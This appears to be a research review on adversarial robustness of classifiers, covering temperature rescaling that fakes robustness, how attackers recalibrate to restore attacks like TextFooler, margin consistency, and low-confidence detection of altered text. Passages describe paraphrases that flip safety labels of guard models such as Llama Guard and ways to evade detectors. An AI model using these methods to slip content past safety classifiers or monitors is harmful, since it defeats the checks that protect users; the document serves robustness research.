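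High confidence reliably predicted that a label would hold only when the label was "safe". For two of the models, answers confidently labeled "unsafe" flipped more often than ambiguous ones. The rates for unsafe answers are probably rough, because three of them are exactly 50%, 60% and 75%, which suggests that very few answers fell into that group. A likely reason for the difference is that most answers were harmless, so many of the "unsafe" labels were mistakes that a rewording could easily undo.

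The low flip rates for safe answers also depended on the kind of rewording. When Pinneri and Louizos had the answers rewritten in unusual styles, such as legal jargon or pirate talk, the share of answers confidently classified as safe that flipped rose from 0.25% to 6.47% for the larger Llama Guard and from 0.06% to 18.90% for the larger Granite Guardian.

Two studies of models that take both images and text found a clearer link between confidence and flipping. *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026) reworded medical questions about images. In a model trained to resist rewording, 114 of 861 predictions flipped, and the entropy of the original answer distinguished these from the rest with an AUROC of 0.823. AUROC is the probability that a random flipped case scores higher than a random stable one, and 0.5 is chance level. Setting aside the 20% of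 questions with the highest entropy roughly halved the flip rate. *When Irrelevant Text Matters* (2026) added irrelevant text to yes-or-no questions and found that answers with small margins flipped far more often than those with large margins.

The second of these studies also gives a reason. Adding the irrelevant text changed a margin $m_0$ to approximately $a m_0 + b$, with the same $a$ and $b$ for all questions in a test. A "yes" therefore flips if its margin was below $-b/a$. If $a$ is 0.9 and $b$ is −0.9, every "yes" with a margin under 1 becomes a "no" and the others stay "yes". When an edit affects every input in nearly the same way, the original margin is almost enough to predict which answers will flip.

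Confidence and robustness are partly linked by arithmetic, because an edit flips a label only if it closes the margin, the gap between the top logit and a rival's. Comparing each margin with the logit change measured on the same pair of inputs therefore has a certain outcome and tests nothing, as *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) points out for image classifiers. The open question is how much the logit change varies from text to text. Rewording that ignores the classifier may change the logits of most texts by similar amounts, but an adversary looks for the most damaging edit to each text, and the possible damage depends on the text and on the words the attack may use.

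## Can high confidence make a classifier look more robust than it is?

Rescaling a classifier's logits makes it more confident but no more robust. It can look more robust in tests because most attacks use its predicted probabilities to guide their edits. In 2024, Raina and colleagues rescaled the logits of a sentiment classifier and tripled its accuracy under one attack.

### What the temperature changes

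With two labels, a margin $m$ and a temperature $T$, the confidence is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 moves confidence towards 0.5, and one below 1 moves it towards 1. Neither changes the labels or the minimum edit counts.

The attacker, however, gets different feedback. In the table, a swap lowers one text's margin from 2.2 to 1.2, nearly halfway to a flip.

| Temperature | Confidence before the swap | Confidence after the swap | Drop |
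|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.555 | 0.530 | 0.025 |
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.769 | 0.13 |
| 0.1 | 0.9999999997 | 0.999994 | 0.000006 |
| 0.05 | almost exactly 1 | 0.99999999996 | 0.00000000004 |

With unlimited precision, even a tiny drop in confidence could guide an attack, because with two labels a smaller margin always means a lower probability. But programs usually store probabilities as 32-bit floating-point numbers, and the largest such number below 1 is about 0.99999994. Once the margin divided by the temperature exceeds about 17, the confidence is stored as exactly 1.

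At a temperature of 0.05, the swap appears to have no effect. TextFooler keeps a swap only if it lowers the probability, so it would discard this one. It also can't rank the words properly, because deleting any of them seems to change nothing. It can still find a single swap that flips the label, since a new label is visible whatever the probabilities are, but it can no longer build up a series of swaps that flip the label only in combination.

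### One classifier at three levels of confidence

Raina and colleagues tested this on the DeBERTa classifier for Rotten Tomatoes, whose average confidence is 97.08%. By changing only the temperature, they made an overconfident version that averaged 99.98% and an underconfident one that averaged 50.00007%. They ran four attacks on each: BAE, TextFooler, PWWS and DeepWordBug, which misspells words. In two further tests, the attacker first corrected the temperature. The table shows accuracy under attack. Without an attack, accuracy is 88.96% in every row, because changing the temperature doesn't change the predicted labels.

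| Classifier | BAE | TextFooler | PWWS | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 31.39% | 17.82% | 20.42% | 20.11% |
| Overconfident | 37.71% | 54.35% | 59.29% | 65.60% |
| Overconfident, temperature corrected | 31.39% | 17.82% | 20.45% | 21.64% |
| Underconfident | 31.21% | 20.98% | 25.17% | 32.18% |
| Underconfident, temperature corrected | 31.44% | 17.82% | 20.86% | 21.98% |

Raina and colleagues call the apparent gain an illusion of robustness and attribute it to a disrupted search. To check this, they compared how the attacks ranked the words of each text on the original classifier and on the overconfident one. The average rank correlation was only 0.28 for PWWS and 0.29 for TextFooler. With two labels, both rankings would be identical in exact arithmetic, so the low correlations suggest that rounding changed the order, although Raina and colleagues do not say this.

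If rounding hides all partial progress, the remaining flips should mostly be those that need only one word swap. On Rotten Tomatoes, TextFooler flipped 71 of every 100 texts on the original classifier and 35 on the overconfident one, or about 49% as many. As a rough check, the table compares such percentages, calculated from the accuracies, with the share of flips that changed only one word when Xu and colleagues attacked BERT.

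| Dataset and attack | Flips that survived overconfidence (DeBERTa) | Flips that changed one word (BERT) |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, TextFooler | 49% | 49% |
| Film reviews, BAE | 89% | 67% |
| AG News, TextFooler | 14% | 17% |
| AG News, BAE | 53% | 36% |

The two columns come from different classifiers, so the close match for TextFooler is partly luck. The higher survival rates for BAE are not surprising, because a greedy attack sometimes changes two words when the second alone would have been enough.

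This also explains why the apparent gain in robustness is larger on AG News, where most flips need several words. On 1,000 news items, overconfidence raised accuracy under TextFooler from 31.63% to 84.79%. The classifier would look highly robust under the standard attack alone, although the edits that break the original also break it. On Twitter Emotions, accuracy rose only from 5.77% to 16.62%. On Rotten Tomatoes, BERT and RoBERTa behaved like DeBERTa, with accuracy rising from 21.01% to 45.84% and from 17.01% to 53.63%, respectively.

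Underconfidence hindered attacks much less on Rotten Tomatoes than on AG News, where it raised accuracy under TextFooler to 59.17%. On Rotten Tomatoes, a confidence of 50.00007% still gives the attacker a coarse signal. Neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers just above 0.5 are about 0.00000006 apart, so that confidence is about a dozen steps away from a tie.

### Adversarial training that created the illusion by accident

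A developer can also make a classifier overconfident by accident. Raina and colleagues adapted Danskin's Descent Direction, a 2023 adversarial training method originally tested on images. During training, the method shifts the word vectors in harmful directions and teaches the classifier to keep the right label. The resulting DeBERTa classifier had an accuracy of 56.54% under TextFooler, three times that of ordinary training. After the attacker corrected the temperature, its accuracy was 18.36%, about half a percentage point above ordinary training.

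The classifier's average confidence was 99.97% because of one step in its training. Training adjusts the weights along a gradient, and this method rescales every gradient to the same length. When Raina and colleagues left out the rescaling, average confidence was 96.98%. When they followed the usual practice of shortening only the gradients that were too long, it was 97.16%. Adding the rescaling to ordinary training, without adversarial examples, raised confidence to 99.96% and accuracy under TextFooler to 47.22%, but that accuracy fell to 18.79% once the attacker corrected the temperature.

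A likely reason is that the loss gradient shrinks as confidence grows, so ordinary training slows down on texts the classifier already gets right. Training with gradients of a fixed length keeps pushing the logits apart.

The illusion can reverse a comparison between two defences. Raina and colleagues varied how many steps the method takes to find each harmful shift. Accuracy under PWWS was 61.07% with three steps and 40.06% with seven, so the weaker training seemed better. After correction, accuracy was 23.08% with three steps and 31.21% with seven. Results with the longer searches varied widely between training runs, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

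Other adversarial training methods showed no illusion of robustness as long as they left out the rescaling. With PGD, for example, accuracy under TextFooler was 19.92% before correction and 19.90% after. The real gains were small, with four such methods reaching between 15.13% and 22.36% accuracy under TextFooler, compared with 17.82% for ordinary training.

### How the attacker corrects the temperature

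The attacker can copy the classifier, rescale the copy's output with a different temperature, run the attack on the copy, and submit the altered texts it finds to the original. Any text that changes the copy's label also changes the original's, because the temperature never affects the label. Raina and colleagues describe two ways of choosing the temperature.

The simpler method is standard calibration. The attacker gets the classifier's logits for texts with known labels and looks for the temperature that makes the correct labels most probable. On the overconfident classifier, this lowered average confidence from 99.98% to 90.36% and removed almost all of the illusion of robustness. It failed on the underconfident classifier, where average confidence stayed at 50.00004% and accuracy under TextFooler stayed at 21.89%. Raina and colleagues suggest that the right temperature is harder to find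 there because it must lie between 0 and 1, whereas for an overconfident classifier it can be any number above 1.

The other method searches directly for the temperature at which an attack lowers accuracy the most. The attacker runs DeepWordBug on a set of validation texts at one temperature, measures the accuracy, and tries another. Accuracy under attack is high at both extremes and falls smoothly towards a minimum in between, so a standard search for the minimum needs only a few trials. This method also worked on the underconfident classifier, as the last row of the earlier table shows.

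The direct search is slower than calibration. It also sends the classifier thousands of nearly identical texts, so the company running the classifier may notice and block the sender. Calibration needs only ordinary texts. Raina and colleagues recommend that everyone who evaluates robustness correct the temperature, at least by calibration.

Other shortcuts work less well. If the attacker alters texts to fool the ordinary DeBERTa classifier and then tries them on the classifier with 56.54% accuracy under TextFooler, the second classifier's accuracy falls only to 52.47%. Raina and colleagues also tried Platt scaling, a calibration method with more adjustable parameters, instead of a single temperature. On the underconfident classifier, it raised average accuracy under TextFooler to 70.33%, with large differences between runs. Unlike a temperature, Platt scaling can change the order of the logits,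 so a text that fools the rescaled copy may not fool the original.

Finding the temperature may require very little access. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) calibrated large language models using one yes-or-no answer per example about whether a probability passed a threshold. With 1,024 questions, this improved calibration almost as much as full probabilities did for most models and datasets. The tests did not involve attacks. An attacker also needs scores precise enough to rescale, which a service that reports only "1.000" does not provide. Against such a service, the attacker has to use a label-only attack, which the temperature cannot affect.

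### Training at a high temperature

Rescaling a finished classifier gives no protection, but raising the temperature during training can give some. At a training temperature of 200, a logit margin of 2.2 gives a confidence of only 0.503, and a confidence of 0.90 requires a margin of 440. Training at this temperature therefore pushes the logits much further apart. The owner then runs the classifier at a temperature of 1.

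Raina and colleagues trained DeBERTa this way on Rotten Tomatoes, using gradients of a fixed length to keep accuracy from dropping. The table gives averages over three training runs.

| Training temperature | Attacker corrects temperature | Accuracy without attack | BAE | TextFooler | PWWS | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 88.56% | 32.40% | 18.79% | 21.36% | 21.11% |
| 200 | No | 87.55% | 38.87% | 56.62% | 61.01% | 67.20% |
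| 200 | Yes | 87.55% | 35.83% | 26.83% | 31.49% | 35.18% |

Under TextFooler, the apparent gain was 38 points, but only 8 remained after correction. The remaining gain came with a one-point drop in accuracy on unaltered texts, which is worth accepting if the gain is reliable. However, the gain varied from run to run, and the accuracy of 26.83% had a standard deviation of 4.57 points.

Raina and colleagues suggest that the classifier is more robust because an attacker has to move the logits further to change the label. Wider margins alone can't explain this, because each edit may also move the logits further. If training made both the margins and the effect of each edit 200 times larger, the attacker could undo the change by dividing the logits by 200. But training changes the weights, so unlike rescaling, it can widen the margin by more than it increases the effect of each edit. The 8 points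 suggest that this happened for some texts. Raina and colleagues measured the spread of the logits but not the effect of single edits, and they leave a rigorous explanation to future work.

Training at a temperature of 200 also combined well with adversarial training on Rotten Tomatoes, raising corrected accuracy under TextFooler by 5 to 12 points across four adversarial training methods. It did not help against attacks already used in training. When the training data included texts altered by DeepWordBug, accuracy under that attack was 37.43% at the normal temperature and 36.40% at the high one.

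Results on other datasets were mixed. On Twitter Emotions, a temperature of 20 left accuracy under TextFooler almost unchanged. A temperature of 200 raised it from 6.53% to 11.82% but lowered accuracy on ordinary tweets from 92.72% to 85.67%. On the full AG News training set, a temperature of 20 lowered accuracy under TextFooler from 29.46% to 23.50%, but with only 10,000 training items from the same dataset, it raised accuracy from 32.33% to 38.33%. Raina and colleagues could not explain the difference. They found that the best temperature for a dataset was similar for all four attacks, so a developer can choose it by testing with one attack.

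Image classifiers trained at high temperature can seem more robust than they are. In *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax for Classification*, Xuan, Yang and Li (2025) trained a network on CIFAR-10 at temperatures from 0.1 to 100 and tested it at a temperature of 1. Under PGD, an attack that follows the gradient of the loss, accuracy rose from 0% after training at a temperature of 1 to 94.29% after training at 100. Under another attack, C&W, it rose only from 19.19% to 37.32%.

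Xuan and colleagues tested at a temperature of 1 to avoid weakening the gradients that the attacks use. But a network trained with its logits divided by 100 becomes extremely confident without the division, and the gradient of the loss nearly vanishes. They did not correct the temperature before attacking, so most of the 94% may be an illusion of the same kind. Their explanation is instead that high-temperature training leaves no single wrong label closer than the others, so an attack without a target has no clear direction. They accept that the network is not robust against attacks that aim at one chosen wrong label.

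### When rescaling changes the order of the texts

When there are only two labels, changing the temperature does not change how texts rank by confidence. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026), a study of language models that may decline to answer, also notes this. The scores that Raina and Gales reported for confidence on SST, which has two labels, would therefore be the same at any temperature, as long as rounding does not create ties. The scores for Twitter Emotions, which has six labels, might change.

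With three or more labels, changing the temperature can change which of two inputs has the higher confidence, because confidence also depends on the labels below the top two. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) gives an example in which one input has a confidence of 0.576 and another 0.512. At a temperature of 3, the first falls to 0.411 and the second to 0.428. The following logits for three labels produce these numbers.

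| | Gap between top label and each rival | Confidence at temperature 1 | Confidence at temperature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First input | 1.0 and 1.0 | 0.576 | 0.411 |
| Second input | 0.1 and 3.0 | 0.512 | 0.428 |

The second input's top two labels are almost tied, so a tiny change can flip its label. At a temperature of 3 it still has the higher confidence, because its remaining label has a much lower logit. The logit margin avoids this problem because dividing all logits by the same number doesn't change the order of the margins, as *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) points out. With more than two labels, the margin is therefore the better measure for ranking texts by how close they are to a flip.

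### Larger models

Raina and colleagues tested only models of about BERT's size and acknowledge the lack of larger generative models as a limitation. They chose small models partly because these were still competitive with larger ones at classification. Mistral-7B was no more accurate than DeBERTa on Rotten Tomatoes, even after seeing five examples, though it has more than 60 times as many parameters.

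Rescaling did not change which labels flipped in the guard models that Pinneri and Louizos studied, which have up to nine billion parameters. For the larger Llama Guard, applying the best temperature, 5, reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 25.6 to 17.4 points. The share of answers that a paraphrase could flip stayed at 59.09% for answers labelled unsafe and 0.54% for those labelled safe. The rates for the other five models did not change either. The paraphrasing did not use the guard's scores, so changing the temperature could not disrupt it.

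Pinneri and Louizos also write that calibration can reduce the variability that paraphrases cause. It brings the scores closer together when it moves them all towards 0.5, but it doesn't make the labels vary less. Retraining the larger Llama Guard to give all paraphrases of an answer the same score did change the labels, lowering the flip rate to 50.00% for unsafe answers but raising it to 1.59% for safe ones. Retraining also reduced the gap between confidence and accuracy to 18.2 points, about as much as adjusting the temperature did.

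Flip rates for groups of confident answers need care for the same reason. At a temperature of 5, a guard model gives a score of at least 0.75 only to answers that scored at least 0.996 before scaling, so far fewer answers count as "confidently safe." The flip rate in that group can change even though every label stays the same.

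## In which settings has the margin predicted robustness well?

The logit margin has predicted robustness best in two settings, both involving images. In one, the classifiers had been trained to withstand attacks. In the other, the changes to the images were small and random rather than chosen to cause an error.

### Margin consistency

Ngnawé and colleagues call a classifier margin-consistent if it ranks inputs in the same order by logit margin as by distance to the decision boundary. If $m(x)$ is the margin of an input and $d(x)$ its distance, then for any two inputs

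$$d(x_1) \le d(x_2) \iff m(x_1) \le m(x_2)$$

The margin need not be proportional to the distance, because only the order matters.

They prove that a margin threshold can perfectly separate non-robust inputs from robust ones, for every choice of distance $\epsilon$, if and only if the classifier is margin-consistent. An input is non-robust if it lies within $\epsilon$ of the boundary. In a margin-consistent classifier, the margin of the non-robust input furthest from the boundary works as the threshold. Every other non-robust input is at most as far away, so its margin is at most as large. Every robust input is further away, so its margin is larger.

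For the other direction, suppose one input is further from the boundary than another but has a smaller or equal margin. If distance means the number of swaps, text B and text C from the linear model are such a pair. Text B needs five swaps and has a margin of 2.2, while text C needs one and has a margin of 4.6. A threshold that flags text C as flippable with one swap has to be at least 4.6, so it also wrongly flags text B. A classifier with even one such pair therefore fails for some choice of $\epsilon$.

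### Results on 32 image classifiers

No real network is perfectly margin-consistent, so Ngnawé and colleagues measured how close 32 image classifiers came. All were adversarially trained, 19 on CIFAR-10 and 13 on CIFAR-100, and most came from RobustBench, a public collection of defended models.

They estimated the distances by running an attack called FAB on all 10,000 test images of each dataset. FAB searches for the smallest change that flips the label, where the size of a change is the largest change to any pixel. Like any attack, it gives only an upper bound on the true distance, so they checked it against AutoAttack, a strong combination of several attacks. For each network, they compared accuracy under AutoAttack with the share of images that the network labelled correctly and FAB could not flip within the same size limit. The two figures differed by an average of 1.3 percentage points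 on CIFAR-10 and 0.48 on CIFAR-100, so the estimated distances are probably close to the true ones.

They then compared the two rankings using the Kendall rank correlation, the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The correlation was between 0.68 and 0.85 for 30 of the 32 networks. A correlation of 0.68 means that the margin orders 84% of pairs correctly, and 0.85 means more than 92%.

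The table also shows how well the margin identified images whose classification could be flipped by changing each pixel by at most 8 out of 255 brightness levels. The limit was 4 for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs with 1,000 labels. The last column gives the share of robust images that the margin also flags when it catches 95% of the non-robust ones. The margin did badly on two networks, DI0 and XU80.

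| Networks | Score | Kendall correlation | AUROC | Robust images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 on CIFAR-10 | Logit margin | 0.68 to 0.82 | 0.930 to 0.979 | 13% to 33% |
| 13 on CIFAR-100 | Logit margin | 0.74 to 0.85 | 0.944 to 0.980 | 12% to 30% |
| 5 on ImageNet | Logit margin | 0.63 to 0.78 | 0.910 to 0.963 | 25% to 36% |
| DI0 (CIFAR-10) | Logit margin | 0.28 | 0.675 | 83% |
| DI0 (CIFAR-10) | Learned substitute | 0.57 | 0.885 | 51% |
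| XU80 (CIFAR-10) | Logit margin | 0.43 | 0.833 | 83% |
| XU80 (CIFAR-10) | Learned substitute | 0.62 | 0.937 | 33% |

These results are much better than any reported for confidence on attacked text. They are good enough to rank images by risk, but not to be certain that a particular image is robust. Even with the best network, catching 95% of the weak images means also flagging an eighth of the robust ones.

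A network's robustness does not determine its margin consistency. XU80 classified 63.89% of images correctly under attack, the third-highest on CIFAR-10, but its margins predicted robustness poorly. The least robust network, with 18.95% on CIFAR-100, had a correlation of 0.83. Both exceptions come from training methods that directly increase the distance between images and the boundary. Such training may increase the distances without changing the margins in proportion, but two networks are too few to tell.

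For each exception, Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small five-layer network to estimate the distance from the classifier's features. They used 5,000 training images whose distances they had already estimated, holding back a fifth for validation. The network's estimate, which they call a pseudo-margin, ranked images much better than the logit margin did, as the table shows. The features of DI0 and XU80 therefore contained information about distance that the logits had lost. Raina and Gales's text detector works in much the same way. It failed to carry over to another attack, but that is less of a concern here because inputs that are weak against one image attack are largely weak against others.

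A margin-consistent classifier also takes less compute to evaluate. One can attack a few hundred images, find the margin that best separates those whose predicted label changes from those whose label doesn't, and then count how many of the remaining images are correctly classified and above that margin. With 300 attacked images, the estimated accuracy under attack was in most cases within 2 points, on average, of the accuracy measured by attacking the whole CIFAR-10 test set, but the estimate was poor for DI0 and XU80.

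### Why the two rankings might agree

As with word edits, the margin ranks images correctly by robustness if it falls at about the same rate for each image on the way to the decision boundary.

Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that in most of their networks, the features preserve distances near each image up to a fixed factor, at least in the directions that lead to the boundary. The nearest boundary point to an image then corresponds to the nearest boundary point to its features. Since the logit margin roughly measures the distance to the boundary in the features, it also ranks images by their distance to the boundary in the input, provided the factor is similar across images. In their networks, the distance an image has to move to reach the boundary correlated with the distance its features moved, which in turn correlated with the logit margin. These correlations fit the explanation but don't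 show what causes them.

Adversarial training could plausibly produce margin consistency without anyone aiming for it. It penalises a network whenever a small change to a training image raises the loss sharply, so it flattens the places where the loss is steepest first and leaves less variation in steepness from image to image. But it does not guarantee margin consistency, as DI0 and XU80 show. Ngnawé and colleagues raise the possibility, for later work, that too much training might undo it. When a network keeps training long after it labels every training image correctly, the features of all images with the same label bunch together around one point, which leaves less information about how far each image is from the boundary.

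A known Lipschitz constant, the limit on how fast the logits can change, guarantees only that an image's margin is at most a fixed multiple of its distance to the decision boundary. An image with a large margin must therefore be far from the boundary, but one with a small margin can be near or far, so the constant isn't enough for margin consistency. For example, if the multiple is 1, an image at distance 2 can have a margin of 1.8 while an image at distance 4 has a margin of 0.5, and the margin then ranks them in the wrong order.

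Ngnawé and colleagues studied only defended networks because they think distances may mean little in a network that an attack can fool on every image. At any practical limit on the size of the attack, all of that network's images are non-robust, so a threshold has nothing to separate. The margin would then have little practical use, but it might still rank the images correctly, since a much smaller limit would divide them into weaker and stronger ones. All 32 networks in the study were defended, so the results don't show whether the margin ranks images correctly in undefended ones.

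### Random changes

A random change does not depend on the input, so it usually moves the logits much less than the worst change of the same size. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, from October 2026, examines six mild changes to images: a two-degree rotation, slight increases in brightness and contrast, faint noise, light blur and compression. The main analysis covers 84 runs on photographs and retinal scans, with image classifiers that each had a standard pretrained network and a newly trained last layer.

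The average rank correlation between an image's margin and the number of changes under which it kept its label was 0.55. This is modest next to the Kendall figures and probably understates the link, because most images kept their label under all six changes and these ties limit the correlation. If one image in five ever changed label, and those were exactly the images with the smallest margins, the correlation would be only about 0.7. When confidence was held fixed, the correlation fell to 0.07, so margin and confidence carried nearly the same information about which labels would hold.

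The study infers that the images that flip are mostly those with small margins, but it does not count them. In convolutional networks, the older type of network in the study, the size of the logit change had a correlation of −0.02 with the margin. Logits therefore changed about as much for images with large margins as for those with small ones, and changes of similar size flip the small-margin images first. The inference is reasonable, but a table of flip rates by margin would make it firmer.

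The margin is much better at ranking images by their robustness to one kind of change than pixel distance is at comparing different kinds of change. On CIFAR-10, compression moved images about half as far in pixel distance as extra brightness did, but it flipped 21.7% of the labels, compared with 2.8% for brightness.

Random changes also allow a guarantee without a Lipschitz constant. The procedure takes 1,000 sample images, without needing their correct labels, and records the largest logit change that any of the six operations causes in each. A label can flip only if the margin is at most $\sqrt{2}$ times the size of that change, so the procedure multiplies each recorded value by $\sqrt{2}$ and uses the 50th largest result as the threshold. It certifies a new image if the margin is above the threshold. If the new image comes from the same source as the sample, the chance that it is certified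 and its label then flips is at most 5%.

At that setting, the procedure certified 23.2% of the images across the 84 runs. Only 0.02% of all images were certified and then flipped, and the highest rate in any single run was 0.3%. The share certified varied with the classifier and the dataset, from 1.2% for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 to 63.5% for newer networks on a set of clearer photographs. The actual flip rate was far below 5% because the procedure assumes that each logit change pushes straight towards the boundary, which random changes rarely do.

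### What altered copies add to the margin

*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* tests a related task, detecting wrong predictions. It examines whether a classifier's label stability across altered copies of an image adds information beyond the margin. On ordinary images, a score combining label stability with changes in confidence reached an AUROC of 0.819 with convolutional networks, compared with 0.876 for confidence alone, and took 8 to 15 times as long to compute. Among images with similar margins, the size of the logit change separated right from wrong predictions with an AUROC of 0.515, barely above chance. Adding information from the copies to a predictor that already used the margin raised its AUROC by 0.003.

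The copies did help where something had inflated the classifier's confidence. On photographs with added noise, the stability score beat the margin by 0.05 to 0.11 in AUROC. Blurring a noisy image removes some of the noise, so a label that changes after blurring probably depended on the noise. But the gain from adding the copies to confidence fell to 0.002 when the predictor had been trained only on other kinds of damage and was then tested on noise.

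Stability also separated attacked images from clean ones, with an AUROC of 0.83. Confidence scored 0.37, worse than chance, because the attack had made the classifier more confident. An adversary who knew about the check could defeat it by searching for changes that were both harmful and stable. In a test that allowed larger changes, this attack lowered stability's AUROC from 0.81 to 0.09, but the share of attacks that changed the label also fell from 98% to 6%. The study tried only one such attack, so a better one might evade the check and still change the label.

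For text, stability under random changes is a poor substitute for robustness. BERT kept its label under most of Yang and colleagues' random substitutions but not under those their search chose.

### Does the result carry over to text?

The definition has to be weakened slightly for word edits. The minimum edit count is a whole number, so many texts are equally far from the boundary. Under the original definition, two reviews that both flip after one swap would need identical margins, which almost never happens. The threshold still works if every text that needs more edits has a larger margin than every text that needs fewer. For images, distances vary almost continuously and ties are rare, so the change hardly matters.

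Distances are also harder to measure for text than for images. FAB gets close to the true distance because it can shift every pixel by any small amount. Common text attacks change more words than necessary, and different attacks identify different texts as weak. A low correlation between margin and measured edits could therefore come from the attack rather than the classifier, unless the test used exact edit counts such as TextVerifier's.

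The explanation based on preserved distances doesn't transfer easily to text either. It concerns small steps towards a boundary, while a word swap jumps from one point to another with nothing in between. Many adversarial training methods for text take small steps in the word vectors. They might make a classifier margin-consistent for distances between vectors and still leave its margins a poor guide to how many words an attacker has to change.

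After correcting for overconfidence, Raina and colleagues found that adversarially trained text classifiers also remain about as easy to fool as ordinary ones. This suggests that adversarial training changes text classifiers much less than image classifiers. If this training is what makes margins informative, there is less reason to expect margins to predict robustness in text. Margins could still rank texts well even if the classifiers are easy to fool, since they ranked images well for the image classifier with 18.95% accuracy under attack.

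Some recent work on language models already treats the margin as a sign of fragility. In *FragileFlow*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three small language models on multiple-choice questions, altering the questions with typos, distracting sentences and changes of format. The margin here is the score of the correct option minus the score of the best wrong one, so it is negative when the model is wrong. Each altered question gets a weight

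$$g = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\gamma - \Delta)/\kappa}}$$

where $\Delta$ is the margin, $\gamma$ a safety buffer and $\kappa$ a number that controls how sharply the weight changes. A question with a margin far below the buffer counts almost fully, one at the buffer counts half, and one far above it hardly counts. The buffer is the margin below which a quarter of the altered validation questions fall. Training then penalises probability that leaks to wrong options on the heavily weighted questions, especially when it keeps leaking to the same wrong option.

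In 16 of 18 comparisons, the method improved accuracy on altered questions for the answer option on which the model did worst. With Mistral-7B on a set of science questions, this accuracy rose from 61.18% to 65.96%, although results varied by 4 to 6 points between training runs. The two risk measures that Li and colleagues designed fell in all 18 comparisons. This is less surprising, because both use the same weights as the training penalty.

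These gains fit the idea that small margins mark the questions most likely to flip, but they are not a test of it. The measures describe the trained model as a whole, and training could help even if the weighting emphasized the wrong questions. The alterations were also generic, with no adversary searching for the worst one. Ngnawé and colleagues tested only images, so margin consistency in text classifiers is still a conjecture, and the weak results for confidence on attackable texts are evidence against it.

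The guarantee for random changes may be easier to transfer to adversarial edits than the ranking, because its proof doesn't require the changes to be random. The owner of a review classifier could take 1,000 reviews, try every allowed one-word swap on each, and record each review's largest drop in the gap between the chosen label and any rival. With ten replaceable words per review and five synonyms per word, this would take about 50,000 runs of the classifier. The 50th largest drop would be the threshold for new reviews. For a review from the same source, the chance that its margin exceeds the threshold and a single swap still flips its label would be at most 5%, even if an adversary chose the swap. The guarantee would fail if the adversary also chose which reviews to submit. It might also certify very few reviews, because the threshold could be higher than most margins in a classifier where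 one word can move the logits by nine units.

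## Does low confidence reveal a text that has already been altered?

On average, a classifier is less confident about texts that an attack has altered than about ordinary ones. Its operator could therefore look for attacks without extra computation by flagging low-confidence texts. How many altered texts this catches depends on how confident the classifier is about ordinary texts, how many false alarms the operator accepts, and whether the attacker stops editing as soon as the predicted label changes.

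### Why altered texts score lower

Altered texts tend to score lower because most attacks stop at the first flip. Suppose there are two labels and the original label is still ahead by $m'$ before the last swap. If that swap moves the difference between the logits by $d$, the new label is ahead by

$$m_{\text{new}} = d - m'$$

Because $m'$ is above zero, the new margin is always smaller than $d$. If an attack flips the label through many small swaps, the last swap changes the logits only a little, so the classifier is unsure of the new label. A single powerful swap can produce a much larger margin, as it did in the "Spotless" review.

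In the experiment by Raina and colleagues, altering Rotten Tomatoes sentences with PWWS lowered DeBERTa's average confidence from 97.08% to 86.04%, but its confidence in most of the altered sentences was still high. More than half must have scored above 72%, because if half had scored 72% or less, the average could not have been above 86%.

The drop in confidence almost disappears when the classifier is overconfident. In the version of DeBERTa with rescaled logits, average confidence was 99.98% on the original sentences and 99.95% on the altered ones. At most one altered sentence in 200 could have scored below 90%, so an alarm set at 90% would be nearly useless. An alarm that flags the least confident 5% of ordinary sentences would work about as well as before, because with two labels, rescaling doesn't change how sentences rank by confidence.

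*Understanding, Detecting, and Separating Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Samples in Text Classification* (2022) describes a similar pattern. Confidence was mostly close to 1 on ordinary texts but was spread from the lowest possible value to 1 on altered texts. A low-confidence alarm can catch the altered texts near the bottom of that range, but the classifier is about as confident on those near the top as on ordinary texts.

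### Ranking altered texts is easier than stopping them

Anyone who uses low confidence to flag possibly altered texts has to choose a threshold. A common way is to decide what share of ordinary texts can be wrongly flagged, such as 5%, and set the threshold to match.

Suppose that out of 100 ordinary texts, 90 have a confidence above 0.80, five fall between 0.66 and 0.80, and five fall below 0.66. The threshold for 5% false alarms is then 0.66. If every altered text had a confidence of 0.80, each would score lower than 90 of the 100 ordinary texts, so the AUROC would be 0.90, but the 0.66 threshold would catch none of them. Catching them would require a threshold just above 0.80, which would double the false alarms to 10%.

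To catch a particular altered text, the classifier's owner has to accept false alarms on every ordinary text that has a lower confidence score. Averaged over all altered texts, the required false-alarm rate is one minus the AUROC. At an AUROC of 0.90, catching an altered text therefore means falsely flagging 10% of ordinary texts on average, though the rate is much lower for some altered texts and much higher for others.

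Even a 5% false-alarm rate can be too high when attacks are rare. If 100 of 100,000 texts are altered, that rate produces about 5,000 false alarms. At most 2% of all alarms would be real, even if the classifier gave every altered text low confidence.

### How well it works against word substitutions

In *ADDMU*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2022) tested whether low confidence alone could flag altered texts given to BERT, using a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of ordinary texts. They ran each attack in its usual form, which stops as soon as the classifier's label changes, and in a form that continues until the classifier gives a wrong label a probability of at least 0.9. They chose 0.9 so that the altered texts would have about the same average confidence as ordinary ones. The table shows the share of altered texts that this method caught, compared with the 10% that random flagging would catch.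 Yelp is a collection of customer reviews.

| Dataset | TextFooler, stops at the flip | TextFooler, continues to 0.9 | BAE, stops at the flip | BAE, continues to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 64.0% | 31.2% | 45.1% | 12.8% |
| AG News | 95.2% | 82.0% | 96.0% | 79.2% |
| Yelp | 73.9% | 66.0% | 68.3% | 69.1% |

Low confidence is a good indicator of altered text on AG News and a mediocre one on SST. The number of word swaps in a typical flip may explain much of the difference, since one-word flips are much more common on SST's film reviews. A news item that flips after several swaps, each with a smaller effect, is likely to end up closer to the decision boundary, where confidence is low.

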